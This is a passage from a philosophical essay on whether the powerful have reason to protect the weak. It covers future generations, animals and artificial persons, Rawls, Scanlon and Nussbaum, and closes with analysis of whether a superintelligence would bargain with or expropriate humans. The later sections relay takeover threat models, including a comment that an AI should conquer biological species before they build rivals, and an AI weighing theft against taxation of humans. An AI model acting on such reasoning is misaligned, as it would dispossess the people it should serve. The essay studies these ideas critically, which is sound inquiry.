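Most parents care what happens to their children, whatever the children can offer them. If each generation cares about the next, that concern might reach the people near the barrels, but it weakens at each step. Suppose everyone has one child and gives that child's well-being half the weight of their own. Ben then gives a descendant seven generations away a weight of (1/2)⁷, or 1/128. A loss of 5 units to that person counts as a loss of about 0.04 units to Ben, far less than the 2 he saves. He would store the waste safely only if each generation gave the next at least 88 per cent of the weight it gave itself.

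Real families branch, and if Ben and each of his descendants had two children, he would have 128 descendants by then. If the leak hurt them all, his concern would add up to 5 units, and he would pay for safe storage. But Ben may have no children, or he may bury the barrels near a village where none of his descendants will live, so his affection for the people he thinks of as his own may not protect the people he harms.

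Barry raised a deeper objection, that on this approach "the limits of caring are the limits of justice". If nobody cared about the villagers of 2226, poisoning them would do them no injustice. They, like Rosko, would have claims only if somebody cared about them, and people who take no interest in others would still bury the barrels.

The living may have a selfish interest in having successors at all. Investors who buy a thirty-year bond need taxpayers to exist in thirty years, and those taxpayers will be able to borrow only if lenders expect taxpayers after them. This gives the living a reason not to end the human race, but much less reason to prevent a leak that would leave most of the economy running as before.

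### Repaying the dead through the unborn

People often say that we should leave the world in good condition because our ancestors did so for us. Gosseries (2009), in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, calls this descending reciprocity and compares it with two other models. In ascending reciprocity, workers support the old and expect the young to support them later. Double reciprocity is more direct, because parents raise their children, who later support them in return.

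The descending model extends furthest into the future, and under it Ben is in the wrong. He inherited clean ground, so he should hand on clean ground. Gosseries tests the model by asking why receiving something should oblige anyone to give back, and why the return should go to the next generation rather than the last one. If a neighbour leaves a cake on your doorstep, you may owe her thanks, but it isn't obvious that you owe a cake to a stranger. Fritsch, in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice*, defends the idea that A can give to B and B can give "back" to C. In his view, we depend on earlier generations and are in their debt, and we respond to that debt by taking responsibility for later ones.

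Many people feel that they owe their successors something in return for what they inherited, and that is a reasonable view of fairness. But if Ben is selfish, it gives him no reason to pass on clean ground, because he already has it and the dead can't take it back. It also makes what future people can claim depend on what their predecessors happened to receive. If Cora's generation inherited poisoned ground, it would seem to owe its children nothing better.

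Gosseries also asks how far the models adjust to changes in population. If the next generation is twice as large, handing on the same amount of farmland leaves each person half as much. In *Justice Across Generations*, Gentile (2026) reassesses reciprocity with such imbalances in mind, in both ageing and young societies.

Reglitz doubts that any form of reciprocity can explain what we owe future people. He argues that Heath's model leaves out goods such as the atmosphere and gives the wrong reason for the duties it does support. He thinks future people have claims simply because they will have interests and can live well or badly. On that view, the villagers' illness counts against burying the barrels, whatever anyone did for Ben.

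### Rawls's savings principle

Rawls agreed that each generation should save something for the next, and he sought a "just savings principle" to govern this. In his original position, the parties are behind a veil of ignorance and do not know which generation they belong to. That ignorance is not enough to make them save, because they know their choice cannot change whether earlier generations saved. If a generation gives up 1 unit by saving and the next gains 2, the parties are 1 unit better off saving nothing, whatever they have inherited.

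In 1971, Rawls gave the parties a reason to save for future people by assuming that they care about their offspring, although he otherwise describes them as taking no interest in one another's interests. Barry attacked this assumption when he wrote about the limits of caring. Rawls later replaced it with the condition that the parties must want all previous generations to have followed the principle they choose. If each generation gives up 1 unit and this provides 2 to the next, every generation after the first gains, so the parties have reason to choose saving. Brandstedt notes that the principle can exempt generations too poor to meet their own basic needs.

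Barry preferred this second solution, but he pointed out that it abandons Hume's circumstances of justice. Brandstedt agrees and regrets this, because he thinks it detaches justice from what motivates people. He would rather treat justice as a solution to practical problems that change over time, such as climate change. A contractarian can object more simply that Ben can't affect what his ancestors saved, so he has no selfish reason to choose as if he could.

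It is also unclear who the parties to an agreement between generations would be. Derek Parfit pointed out that who is born depends on which people have children together and when, and that large policies change both. After 200 years, a society that stored its waste safely would probably contain none of the people who would have lived if it had buried the waste. The villager who drinks the poisoned water would never have existed if the waste had been stored safely, so she has no disagreement point from which to measure her loss. This is called the non-identity problem. We also can't imagine gathering everyone who will ever live and asking them to choose a policy, because who will live depends on the policy. *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius and Andersson 2022) finds a related difficulty in theories like Rawls's, which have to settle who "we all" are before they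 can build on beliefs that we all share. Heath says the problem does not arise for his own argument, which relies only on each generation's self-interest and on how it expects later generations to act. Ben's reason to hold back, when he has one, is his own pension, and it doesn't matter to him who is born after Cora as long as someone pays hers.

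## Do contractualists bring the weak back in?

The villagers of 2226 cannot bargain with Ben over his toxic waste, so a contractarian concludes that he owes them nothing. Nussbaum (2003) argues in *Beyond the Social Contract*, lectures that grew into her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), that this kind of reasoning confuses the question of who makes the principles of justice with the question of whom they are made for. She sees no reason why both should have the same answer. Legislators pass laws to protect babies who cannot yet vote, and utilitarians want justice for every creature that can feel, although most of them could never help to frame a principle.

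The charge of confusion is a little unfair to Gauthier, who has a reason for giving the two questions one answer. If people keep the rules for the sake of what others do in return, they have no reason to make rules for someone who does nothing in return. Nussbaum recognises this, and traces the mistake to the theory's account of why people cooperate. The Hedgehog Review's *Human Dignity and Justice* (2007) likewise lists mutual advantage among the assumptions she attacks, along with equality of power between the parties. Contractualists can separate the two questions because they start from people's wish to justify their conduct to one another, though they do so in different ways and not always completely.

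### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls asks what principles people would choose in the "original position", an imagined meeting where, behind a "veil of ignorance", no one knows his own race, sex, class, wealth or talents. They are self-interested, but each has to consider how a principle would affect everyone, because he could turn out to be anyone.

Suppose Strong and Weak have to divide their joint harvest of 16 units from behind the veil. Strong would normally refuse an equal split, but here he doesn't know that he is Strong. If the shares are 12 and 4, he has an even chance of getting either, which averages 8. An equal split gives him 8 for certain, so a cautious person prefers it. Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off reflects the same caution. If the promise of a bigger share made Strong work harder and the harvest rose to 20, they would choose shares of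 11 and 9 over 8 and 8.

The veil therefore takes away Strong's bargaining advantage, but Rawls still has to decide whose lives the parties might turn out to be living. He accepts Hume's conditions of justice, including rough equality of power, and lets the parties know that their strength and intelligence fall within the normal range, so none of them has to prepare for the possibility of being Tom. This is how Rawls came to postpone the question of disability. Nussbaum (2005) concludes that the veil limits self-interest within the original position, but that self-interest still largely determines who is included.

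Rawls leaves animals out as well, because they cannot reciprocate in the way his theory requires. He says we owe them "compassion and humanity", but he sees no natural way to extend the contract to them. Nussbaum thinks compassion is not enough. According to the course notes *Martha Nussbaum*, *Frontiers of Justice* points out that we can feel compassion for an animal suffering from natural causes without blaming anyone. She thinks people who treat an animal cruelly violate its entitlement to better treatment, which makes the cruelty unfair to the animal as well as wrong.

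Her own theory, the capabilities approach, does not rely on a contract. It is based on what each kind of creature needs to flourish, and it treats the most important of those needs as entitlements. The capacity to feel is a plausible minimum condition for having any of these entitlements. Other philosophers have tried to get a similar result by changing what Rawls's parties know.

### Hiding species behind the veil

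In 1979, the philosopher Donald VanDeVeer proposed that the parties should not know their species. Mark Rowlands later argued that they should not know whether they will be rational either. Rawls hides the parties' talents from them because nobody deserves to be born talented, and Rowlands points out that nobody deserves to be born rational or human. If this is a good reason to hide talents, it seems to be a good reason to hide rationality and species too.

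On a hypothetical island with ten people and forty hens, keeping the hens in cramped cages raises each person's well-being by 2 units and lowers each hen's by 3. Parties who know they are human allow the cages. Parties who have an equal chance of being any of the fifty creatures expect to gain 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units from the cages and lose 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so they ban the cages. Under the same uncertainty, parties who want to avoid the worst outcome also ban them.

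Some critics find the exercise incoherent, because a person who is reasoning about principles can't suppose that he is a hen. But the parties only have to be rational while they are choosing. People who write instructions for their care in case they develop dementia reason in the same way about a time when they would be unable to reason.

Reynolds (2014), in *Animal Ethics and Politics Beyond the Social Contract*, makes a more serious objection. He thinks a social contract is meant to let people who disagree about morality set their disputes aside and reason from what they share, and one of those disputes is whether animals count. Anyone who hides the contractors' species behind the veil of ignorance has already decided that animals do count, so the contract can't then be a neutral argument for protecting them. He makes the same objection to giving animals natural rights before the bargaining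 starts, as followers of John Locke do for humans.

In the island example, the parties' choice depends heavily on which creatures are on the list. If the parties might also turn out to be one of ten thousand ants living under the henhouse, and they maximise their average payoff, they will care about little except ants. Someone other than the parties has to decide whether ants belong on the list, because the parties don't know what they could be until the list is complete.

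Reynolds's objection applies equally to Rawls, since a veil of ignorance that leaves out animals isn't neutral either. The objection shows that the contract is not neutral, but it doesn't show that Rowlands is wrong. He argues independently that nobody has done anything to deserve being rational. But if that argument succeeds, it makes most of the case for including animals before the parties meet. Brian Barry made a similar point about the contract on Noah's Ark.

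Rawls could also reply to Rowlands that he hides talents in order to find fair terms between people who already owe one another justice, and that they owe it because they can take part in fair cooperation. On this view, rationality is a condition of membership, so it doesn't matter that nobody deserves it. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that justice is only for those who can take part, an assumption Nussbaum set out to question.

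### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contract has no veil. The people in it know who they are, but they are looking for rules that everyone else could accept too. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find out whether someone can reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burden it would place on him with the burdens the alternatives would place on other people.

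Under a principle that allows people to seize a weaker neighbour's harvest, Strong can raid Weak and gain 1.5 units on top of the 10 he grows, while Weak loses the 2 units he lives on. Weak has a much stronger objection to this principle than Strong has to a ban. It is irrelevant that nobody could stop Strong, because the test is about how a principle affects people's lives, not what they could do to one another if they disagreed.

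Tom can't object to anything, so Scanlon suggests imagining a trustee who objects for him. If a rule let carers leave Tom in pain whenever nobody was watching, his trustee could reasonably reject it. Gauthier also gave each party an ideal representative, but that representative could only bargain with what his client had to offer. Tom's trustee only has to show that things can go well or badly for Tom, and that the rule would make them go badly.

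Scanlon must still explain which beings get a trustee. He includes infants because he thinks infancy is a stage in the life of someone who will normally be able to assess reasons for himself. He thinks we have good reason to treat people like Tom as we treat other humans because they are born to us or to others to whom we must justify ourselves. This includes Tom whether or not anyone loves him. But a trustee for a caged hen could describe the hen's pain just as well as Tom's trustee could describe Tom's, and it is not obvious why being born to human parents should determine which of them gets a trustee.

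Scanlon allows that animals could have trustees too, but he also takes seriously the view that they fall outside the part of morality his theory describes, which is what we owe to each other. Pain is bad whoever feels it, so a person who tortures a hen can do something seriously wrong even if he doesn't owe the hen a justification. An animal loses much less by being excluded in Scanlon's theory than in Gauthier's, because we can still have strong reasons to treat it well.

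But the theory doesn't tell us how strong those reasons are. If people want cheaper eggs and hens would suffer as a result, Scanlon's test can weigh one person's complaint against another's, but it can't weigh a hen's complaint unless she has a trustee. Reynolds discusses a similar but cruder division, which Robert Nozick summed up as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On that view, we may harm an animal if others gain more than it loses, but we may not sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Reynolds finds this view attractive but doubts that people who want to abolish animal farming would accept it. He sees no contract that both sides would recognise as fair, so he expects such disputes to end in political struggle.

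A trustee for animals would also have some evidence to work from. In The New Republic's *Martha Nussbaum’s Case for Animal Rights*, Nussbaum suggests that animals show what they want through sounds, gestures and behaviour. She thinks we could regard them as active citizens if lawmakers took those signs seriously. This would bring animals closer to making the rules themselves, although people would still have to interpret the signs and write the laws.

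Barry based his theory, justice as impartiality, on Scanlon's test. In *Theories of Justice* and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), he argues that just rules are those people could agree on if nobody could use bargaining power to their advantage. He prefers Scanlon's approach to Rawls's veil, which he thinks replaces an agreement between different people with a gamble by one self-interested chooser. He applies the test to a society's basic rules and doesn't require people to be impartial in everyday choices. A father may spend his money on his children rather than on a stranger's, as long as the stranger could reasonably accept the rules that let him do so.

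In the village of twelve, a theorist of mutual advantage had no ground for condemning a rule that excludes the two who can never contribute. Barry can condemn it because each of the two loses 7 units a season under the rule, while each of the others would lose only 0.6 without it. The ten can't defend the rule to the two, or to their trustees, by saying that the two have no way to retaliate.

### Persons who may feel nothing

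Rawls makes full membership of society depend on two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a being could have both without being sentient, that is, without being able to feel anything good or bad. If they are right, an AI system with no inner life could in principle be a person with a claim to justice. They don't think any current system has the two powers, and they expect developers would have to build them in deliberately.

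They argue by examining what each power involves. To have a sense of justice, a citizen has to understand principles of justice, apply them to cases and have an effective desire to act on them. Understanding and applying principles seem to be matters of reasoning. Desire seems more likely to need feeling, and some philosophers think that to desire something is partly to be disposed to feel pleasure at getting it. Others think it is enough to be disposed to bring it about. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite such disagreements, so he couldn't build the first theory of desire into it, because people who hold the second couldn't then share it.

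Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't want to rely on that technicality, so they also ask what feeling would add. They imagine non-sentient systems that work alongside people, follow the principles of justice scrupulously and have aims that a share of the surplus would advance. When it is time to divide the surplus, the humans announce that the machines will get nothing because they lack feelings and so lack "real understanding". But the machines understood enough to help produce the surplus, and they could ask how the humans can be so sure what goes on inside anyone.

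This is a good argument against taking a partner's work and then refusing to pay because he can't prove that he has feelings. But it is persuasive partly because the machines contributed, and as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge, Rawls doesn't make a person's share depend on contribution. A critic could also agree that the machines are excellent partners and still doubt that they lose anything by going unpaid, since nothing will ever feel better or worse to them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that having aims which others can help or frustrate is enough to make justification appropriate. But people could still dispute whether it is enough to give a being something to lose, and Rawls hoped to avoid disputes of that kind.

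They offer another argument about proportion. Suppose a system already has both moral powers, and an upgrade gives it as much feeling as a shrimp. If personhood required sentience, that tiny change would raise the system from the standing of a chair to that of a citizen. A similar complaint applies to any test with a threshold, including their own, because a small improvement in someone's sense of justice could also make him a citizen. They can fairly reply that a sense of justice is at least relevant to citizenship. They think requiring more feeling than a shrimp's would not help much, because officials would then have to examine how much a candidate feels, which would be insulting and which nobody knows how to do.

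They see four ways to respond to the possibility of artificial persons. One could add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's conception, while trying to keep it acceptable to people with different views of the mind. One could replace his conception with a more controversial one that excludes machines. One could extend the existing principles of justice to artificial persons on the same terms as humans. Or one could accept them as persons but rethink what people and machines would owe one another.

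Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer to rethink existing principles to account for artificial persons. An artificial person might copy itself a thousand times before an election and merge the copies afterwards, so we could no longer use "one person, one vote" to decide how many votes to count. Humans may also be unable to imagine an artificial person's position well enough to choose principles for it behind a veil of ignorance. Scanlon's test is hard to apply for a similar reason, since we have little idea what such a being could reasonably reject.

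If justice is owed only to those with the two moral powers, animals remain outside it, as they did for Rawls. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar agree that animals have interests that make moral claims on us, but on the conception they defend, we owe animals compassion and humanity, and we owe justification only to persons. They remark that nobody really disputes that pigs are sentient, and that this does the pigs little good. The same test excludes Tom, though it includes children, who have the potential to develop the powers. So a machine that feels nothing could have a right to a fair share of the harvest, while Tom and the pig, who can both suffer, would have to rely on some other part of morality. People who think the capacity to suffer matters most will see this as a reason to reject the test, but it will seem less strange to someone who thinks justice is about cooperation on fair terms.

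Developers also have to decide how AI systems that are not persons should treat people whose interests conflict. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that such systems approximate what the affected parties would agree to, using simple rules when working out the full agreement would take too much time or computing power. Despite the name, their main version is closer to contractarianism. It chooses the arrangement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. The two farmers would get 12 and 4, so Strong keeps his advantage. If the system also counts Tom as an affected party with nothing to fall back on, the product is largest when each of the three gains 4/3 units. Tom then gets a share without contributing, but only because somebody has already decided to count him. Levine and colleagues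 note that one could use Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection instead.

### Why should Strong comply?

Behind the veil, Strong agreed to split 16 units equally, which gives him 8. Once he knows who he is, he can see that raiding Weak would bring him 11.5, so he gives up 3.5 units by keeping to the principle. He may ask why he should care what he would have chosen without knowing his own strength.

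Contractualists don't give the strong a self-interested reason to include the weak. Rawls explicitly denies that he derives fairness from self-interest, and Nussbaum counts this in his favour because she thinks attempts to derive morality from something non-moral are unpromising. Rawls builds the concern for fairness into the veil of ignorance, while Scanlon and Barry build it into the motives of the people seeking agreement. In each case, the theory protects the weak because it assumes from the start that people want to justify themselves to others, and anyone who lacks that desire has no reason to take part.

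Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly worry that an artificial person might be able to cooperate without needing to. It might live on electricity, survive indefinitely and be much harder to threaten than a human being. They cite Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city. By definition, an artificial person would have an effective desire to act on principles of justice, so it could have a moral motive to cooperate even if it gained nothing. An equally powerful system without that desire would have neither a moral motive to cooperate nor anything to gain from it.

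The contractualist can say that Strong is asking for the wrong kind of reason. If he spares Weak only because he would lose more than he gained from a raid, he has missed what is wrong with robbing Weak, just as Carlsmith's egoist misses what is wrong with beating up a homeless man. Scanlon thinks we have good reason to want to live with others on terms they could not reasonably reject, because that relation to them is valuable. Someone who doesn't care about it is missing something, and the people around him have reason to mind, since he doesn't see them as people he has to answer to. This explains why we should criticise him, even if it doesn't persuade him.

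Contractualists can add that their rivals do no better in these cases. Gauthier's theory gives Strong no selfish reason to spare Tom, and gives Big none to spare Little. If Strong is indifferent and safe from retaliation, neither theory will motivate him to spare Tom. But a contractualist can still say that Strong wrongs his victim, whereas on Gauthier's theory the victim may have no complaint.

People who do care about justice can also give Strong a selfish reason to leave Weak alone. If they always catch him and fine him 2 units whenever he robs Weak, each raid leaves him 0.5 units worse off. They can make him contribute to Tom's care in the same way. This works as long as they are together strong enough to collect the fine.

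## What self-interested reasons do the powerful have to protect the weak?

Strong might hold back from raiding Weak, even if nobody is willing and able to fine him for it, because he could one day be the weaker party. This reason applies even if Weak produces nothing and can't retaliate, so it might protect those with no bargaining power.

### The Melians' warning

Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta contains an early version of the argument. In 416 BC, Athens sent nearly forty ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral. The Athenian envoys demanded submission and refused to discuss justice because they thought questions of right arise only "between equals in power".

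The Melians therefore appealed to Athens's own interests. They said that everyone benefits if people in danger can appeal to what is fair, which they called "our common protection". They argued that Athens needed this protection as much as anyone, because its enemies would take a terrible revenge if its empire fell.

The Athenians replied that they were content to take that risk. They feared a revolt by their own subjects more than defeat by Sparta, and they thought sparing Melos would make them look weak to those subjects. They added that gods and men rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same if they had the power. If that is true, a future conqueror of Athens will do what suits it, whatever Athens did to Melos.

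The Melians refused to submit, and when they surrendered after a siege, the Athenians killed the grown men and sold the women and children into slavery. In 404 BC, Athens surrendered to Sparta. According to the historian Xenophon, the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to Melos, but Sparta spared the city, citing its past services to Greece. So the Melians were right that Athens might one day need mercy, but Athens received it without having shown any to Melos.

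### Insurance between rivals

Athens already knew that it was stronger than Melos. The argument is more persuasive when neither party knows which will end up stronger. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains why. It is about which deals people should make before AI becomes advanced enough to transform the world.

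In its simplest example, one of two parties will get 100 units of resources and the other 25, and each has an even chance of winning. Both are risk-averse, meaning that an extra unit matters less to them the more they already have. If a party's well-being is the square root of its resources, the winner's well-being is 10 and the loser's is 5, so each can expect 7.5 on average. If they agree in advance to split the 125 units equally, each gets 62.5 for certain, which gives a well-being of about 7.91. Both prefer the deal, although each party's expected resources are the same either way.

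Forethought's main example is a much higher-stakes contest between the United States and China. The winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take nearly everything, and controls 10,000 units of resources, while the loser has 1. Each country's well-being rises by the same amount whenever its resources grow tenfold, so 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. At even odds, the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as having 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each country 5,000.

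As one side pulls ahead, there is less to gain from a deal. If the United States has probability p of winning, it will accept no less than 10^(4p) units, and China will accept no less than 10^(4(1 − p)). The rest of the 10,000 units is the surplus they can bargain over.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
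| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | none |

Both sides prefer an equal split to no deal until one side's chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. Forethought shows that waiting for more information reduces the expected surplus from a deal, even if one side is already ahead. For example, if the odds are even now and the next year will make one country 90 per cent likely to win, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever country it is.

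Forethought compares this uncertainty to Rawls's veil of ignorance. Here the ignorance is real, so selfishness is enough to make each rival want a fair share for the loser. But the insurance covers only parties with some chance of winning. A small country with no chance is already in the last row of the table, as is Tom, and the rivals have no more reason to include him than Becker's insurers had.

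### Holding the winner to the deal

Suppose the two countries agree to an equal split and the United States then wins. If it can take all 10,000 units, handing over 5,000 lowers its well-being from 4 to about 3.7 and gets it nothing in return. States often keep treaties to protect their reputation or avoid sanctions, but a country that can take nearly everything has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. The deal made sense because neither side knew who would win. Once the United States knows it has won, it needs some other reason to keep the deal.

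Forethought considers several ways to provide one. The two countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither ever gains a decisive advantage, and punish each other for small violations. This is a repeated game like the one between the two farmers. It works if each can see how strong the other is, both care enough about the future, and no single betrayal can decide the outcome. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles partly to keep both sides vulnerable to retaliation. But a country might develop a decisive technology in secret. And if the plan succeeds, neither country becomes powerless, so the plan doesn't show why a powerful country would spare a powerless one.

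The countries could also make a shorter agreement, for example covering the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years, and renegotiate later. This limits the damage from a bad deal, but whichever country is stronger by then can demand better terms.

More ambitiously, they could build AI systems that enforce the deal even against the country that built them, or jointly create a military force that such systems control. In the example, the winner would honor the deal if the force could otherwise take more than 5,000 units from it. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not, and worries that leaders might not trust such unfamiliar methods. If it did work, a loser with no power left could keep half of everything, but only because it made the deal while it still had a chance of winning.

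### Treating inferiors as one hopes to be treated

A powerful agent may later meet a stronger one. People credit the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about superhuman machines in the 1960s, with a "meta-golden rule" that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. It isn't clear how a selfish agent would benefit from following this rule, since his inferiors can't reward him and his superiors may not know or care what he did.

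The blogger Scott Alexander suggests an answer in a short story, *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017). An alien superintelligence wakes up more than two billion years ago and works out that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe. Any older one would be unbeatable, so it simulates such a rival to negotiate its own surrender. The simulated rival turns out to be frightened too, because when it first woke up, it also had no way to know whether it was the oldest.

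They reach an "acausal" bargain, a version of the insurance argument in which the parties never communicate and each acts on its prediction of how the other reasons. Whichever is stronger will protect the weaker one's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient. It can adopt a mixture of both sets of values or leave the weaker one a star system of its own. In the story's simplest case, with two possible superintelligences a thousand light years apart, each trades an even chance of destruction for near-certain survival.

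The older one then asks for protection for biological species that might create a superintelligence. The younger one objects that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". The older one answers that if such a superintelligence is ever created, it will destroy any other that would not have spared its creators. The younger one agrees to leave such species alone, which explains why humans have never seen any aliens.

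A contributor to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, makes a similar argument that doesn't involve threats. Any agent may be weaker than some other agent. An agent that helps weaker ones follows the rule of an alliance that includes many agents stronger than itself, and it can hope that they will help it in turn. The contributor expects this alliance to be larger than any other and to entrust more resources to members who help more agents. Another participant replied that this didn't match what they had seen of power and negotiation among people.

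### When would mercy pay?

Strong gains 1.5 units by raiding Weak. Suppose he has a one in five chance of meeting someone who can take the 10 units he grows, and that person would treat him exactly as he treated Weak. Raiding then loses him 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average, so he does better to leave Weak alone. If the stronger person copies his behaviour only half the time and otherwise ignores it, the expected loss is 1 unit, and Strong does better to raid.

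So Strong has a selfish reason to show mercy only if it believes that someone stronger may turn up. If the strongest agent knows that it is the strongest, it has no such reason. The second strongest can then expect no mercy from above, whatever it does, so it has no selfish reason to spare those below it either. The same reasoning continues down the hierarchy, much as Ben's pension fails if everyone knows which generation will be last. Alexander's story avoids this problem because no superintelligence can be sure, when it wakes up, that it is the oldest.

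Strong must also expect his treatment of Weak to affect how the stronger agent treats him. A stronger agent looking for partners might want to know whether he is trustworthy, but an agent that can simply take his crop doesn't need to trust him. It might still punish him to uphold a general rule, but a reader commenting on *The Demiurge's Older Brother* points out that attacking an AI that has grown powerful by conquering others could be very dangerous. The reader adds that an AI can't undo its own creation, so it gains nothing by enforcing a rule that protects creators.

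The stronger agent may also think the way Strong does, in which case his decision to spare Weak is evidence that the stronger agent will spare him. But imagining such an agent isn't enough. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *acausal now we could totally acausally bargain with aliens* objects that a character in a story is only as clever as its author makes it. The author can break a deal with the character, and the character can do nothing about it, because its decisions don't really depend on predicting the author. Alexander's superintelligence may be a far better predictor than any human author, but it still has to predict real rivals correctly.

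Some of those rivals may not want insurance. Another reader of the story notes that an AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of filling the whole universe with paperclips to a guarantee of filling half of it. It would have no reason to spare a weaker rival in the hope that a stronger one would spare it.

### How far down should protection reach?

An agent that wants protection from more powerful agents has a selfish reason to set the threshold for protection just below itself. People could agree to spare every rational being, hoping that a superintelligence will do the same, and still keep hens in cages. But the superintelligence could set its own threshold just above people, leaving them unprotected.

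The ordinary golden rule permits some unequal treatment. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick points out that two people's circumstances, or even their natures, can differ in ways that make it wrong for A to treat B as B may rightly treat A. That seems true, since a parent may make decisions for a small child that the child may not make for the parent. But the strong usually get to decide which differences matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* notes that the rule applied to a very limited circle of people in the cultures where it began. One reader of Alexander's story thinks an AI would do best to make peace with other AIs and conquer biological species before those species could build a competitor.

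The best selfish reason to protect more creatures is uncertainty about which creatures a superior species will protect. On the island with ten people and forty hens, each person gains 2 units from keeping the hens in cages. Suppose a superior species might cage the people, and each person would then lose 40 units. The people should free the hens if doing so lowers that risk by more than 5 percentage points. But freeing the hens lowers the risk only if the superior species' treatment of people depends on how people treat hens.

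The hens might do little better under a bargain among agents across the universe. A comment on *acausal normalcy* suggests that agents who reason alike in a very large universe could all follow the same compromise between their different values. Each would have to consider what the others value and how resources are distributed among them. Hens have no resources to contribute, so how well they fared would depend on how much the agents with resources cared about them.

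People's treatment of animals suggests that the argument has little force in practice. Humans have had no visible superior to fear, and they keep animals in factory farms. Many religious people have believed that a far stronger being judges them by how they treat the weak, so the argument should apply to them. Yet many of them have eaten animals, often because they believed their god allowed it, so they still drew a line between humans and animals.

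The LessWrong contributor thinks people are too irrational and limited to follow the rule fully, and sees concern for animal welfare as a step towards it. But most people who protect animals seem to do so because they care about animals. If the argument works, someone who expects AI to surpass humans soon has a selfish reason to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Few people seem to have stopped for that reason.

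### Agreements nobody made

Suppose the United States and China never make a deal to share, and the United States wins. The United States would have agreed to share when the odds were even, but it isn't clear why it should act on an agreement it never made.

Carlsmith raises this objection against Gauthier with the example of the eccentric who pays people to become disposed to tear out their hair when they hear "Eureka!" Suppose you turned down his ten million dollars and later hear someone shout the word. Accepting would have been rational, but that gives you no reason to tear out your hair now. You have even less reason if you never met him. We can imagine an offer that would have made it rational to commit yourself to almost any act, however absurd. So anyone who appeals to an imagined agreement has to explain why that particular agreement matters.

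It is also hard to say how much the parties to the imagined agreement should know. People making real decisions already know a lot about who they are and how strong they are. A ruler might have agreed to protect the poor before he knew he would be rich, but Carlsmith sees no obvious reason to set the agreement at that point rather than another.

The best reply is that a commitment you never made can still matter if other people treat you according to whether you would keep it. In an example from Derek Parfit, you are stranded in the desert, and a driver who can read your character will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him once you arrive. In town, you would gain by keeping your money. But if you were the kind of person who would do that, he would have left you in the desert, whether or not you had promised to pay him.

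This explains why some imagined agreements matter and others don't. The driver's decision to help you depended on whether you would pay, but nobody treats you differently because you would tear out your hair for an offer you never received. Carlsmith would happily pay the driver. He also grants that agents who can recognise one another's character could save a great deal by adopting fair terms without fighting or bargaining first.

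When the younger superintelligence asks why the older one would carry out its threat, the older one cites Parfit's hitchhiker example. But the driver in that example is protected because he could have left the hitchhiker in the desert. A weak country might be in the driver's position if it once had the chance to destroy a rival and held back because it expected mercy in return. The Melians never had such power over Athens, and caged hens have never had it over humans. The Athenians and the hens' keepers would have a selfish reason to show mercy only if some stronger third party could predict whether they would, and would treat them accordingly.

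## Would a superintelligence have reason to bargain with humans?

Carlsmith ends his discussion of Gauthier by suggesting that advanced AI systems might relate to us as Big relates to Little. Philosophers who hope to rebuild ordinary morality out of game theory may be tempted to assume that any agent will cooperate once it is clever enough. Carlsmith worries that this hope distorts the more important task of predicting what such agents will actually do.

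Unless it fears something stronger still, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every domain, has a selfish reason to bargain with humans only if it gains more from a bargain than from anything else it could do with them and what they own. People assume it would bargain because, if moral duties are terms that everyone gains by accepting, a more intelligent agent should notice the gains sooner. But Big understands what Little has to offer, and burns him because he gains more that way. A superintelligence could likewise understand what humans have to offer and still gain more by not bargaining.

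### Four ways to restrain a thief

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare would usually not take everything. In his example, a superintelligence wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc that humans own, which it can buy or steal. Thompson removes the humans' defences one at a time.

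At first, humans can fine the machine or cut off its electricity. The threat deters theft only if humans would rather punish the machine than accept the loss. If punishment costs them 4 units, they will punish a theft of zinc worth 10, so the machine does better to buy the zinc. But they lose less by ignoring a theft of zinc worth 3. Thompson accepts that humans might tolerate some theft by AIs, as societies tolerate some crime.

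In the next case, the machine is too strong to punish, but equally strong machines control the neighbouring territories. If it takes everything people have, they will move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so a patient machine takes only part. This protects people as long as the rivals want what people produce and don't agree to stop competing for them.

Thompson then supposes that people have nowhere to go. He borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, that a ruler with a secure hold on a population has an "encompassing interest" in how much it produces. Suppose the machine gains S if it seizes everything once. People who have lost everything produce much less afterwards, so it can take only s in each later period. With a discount factor of δ, seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). If it instead takes a tax of T every period, and leaves people enough to make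 it worth their while to go on working, it gets T/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

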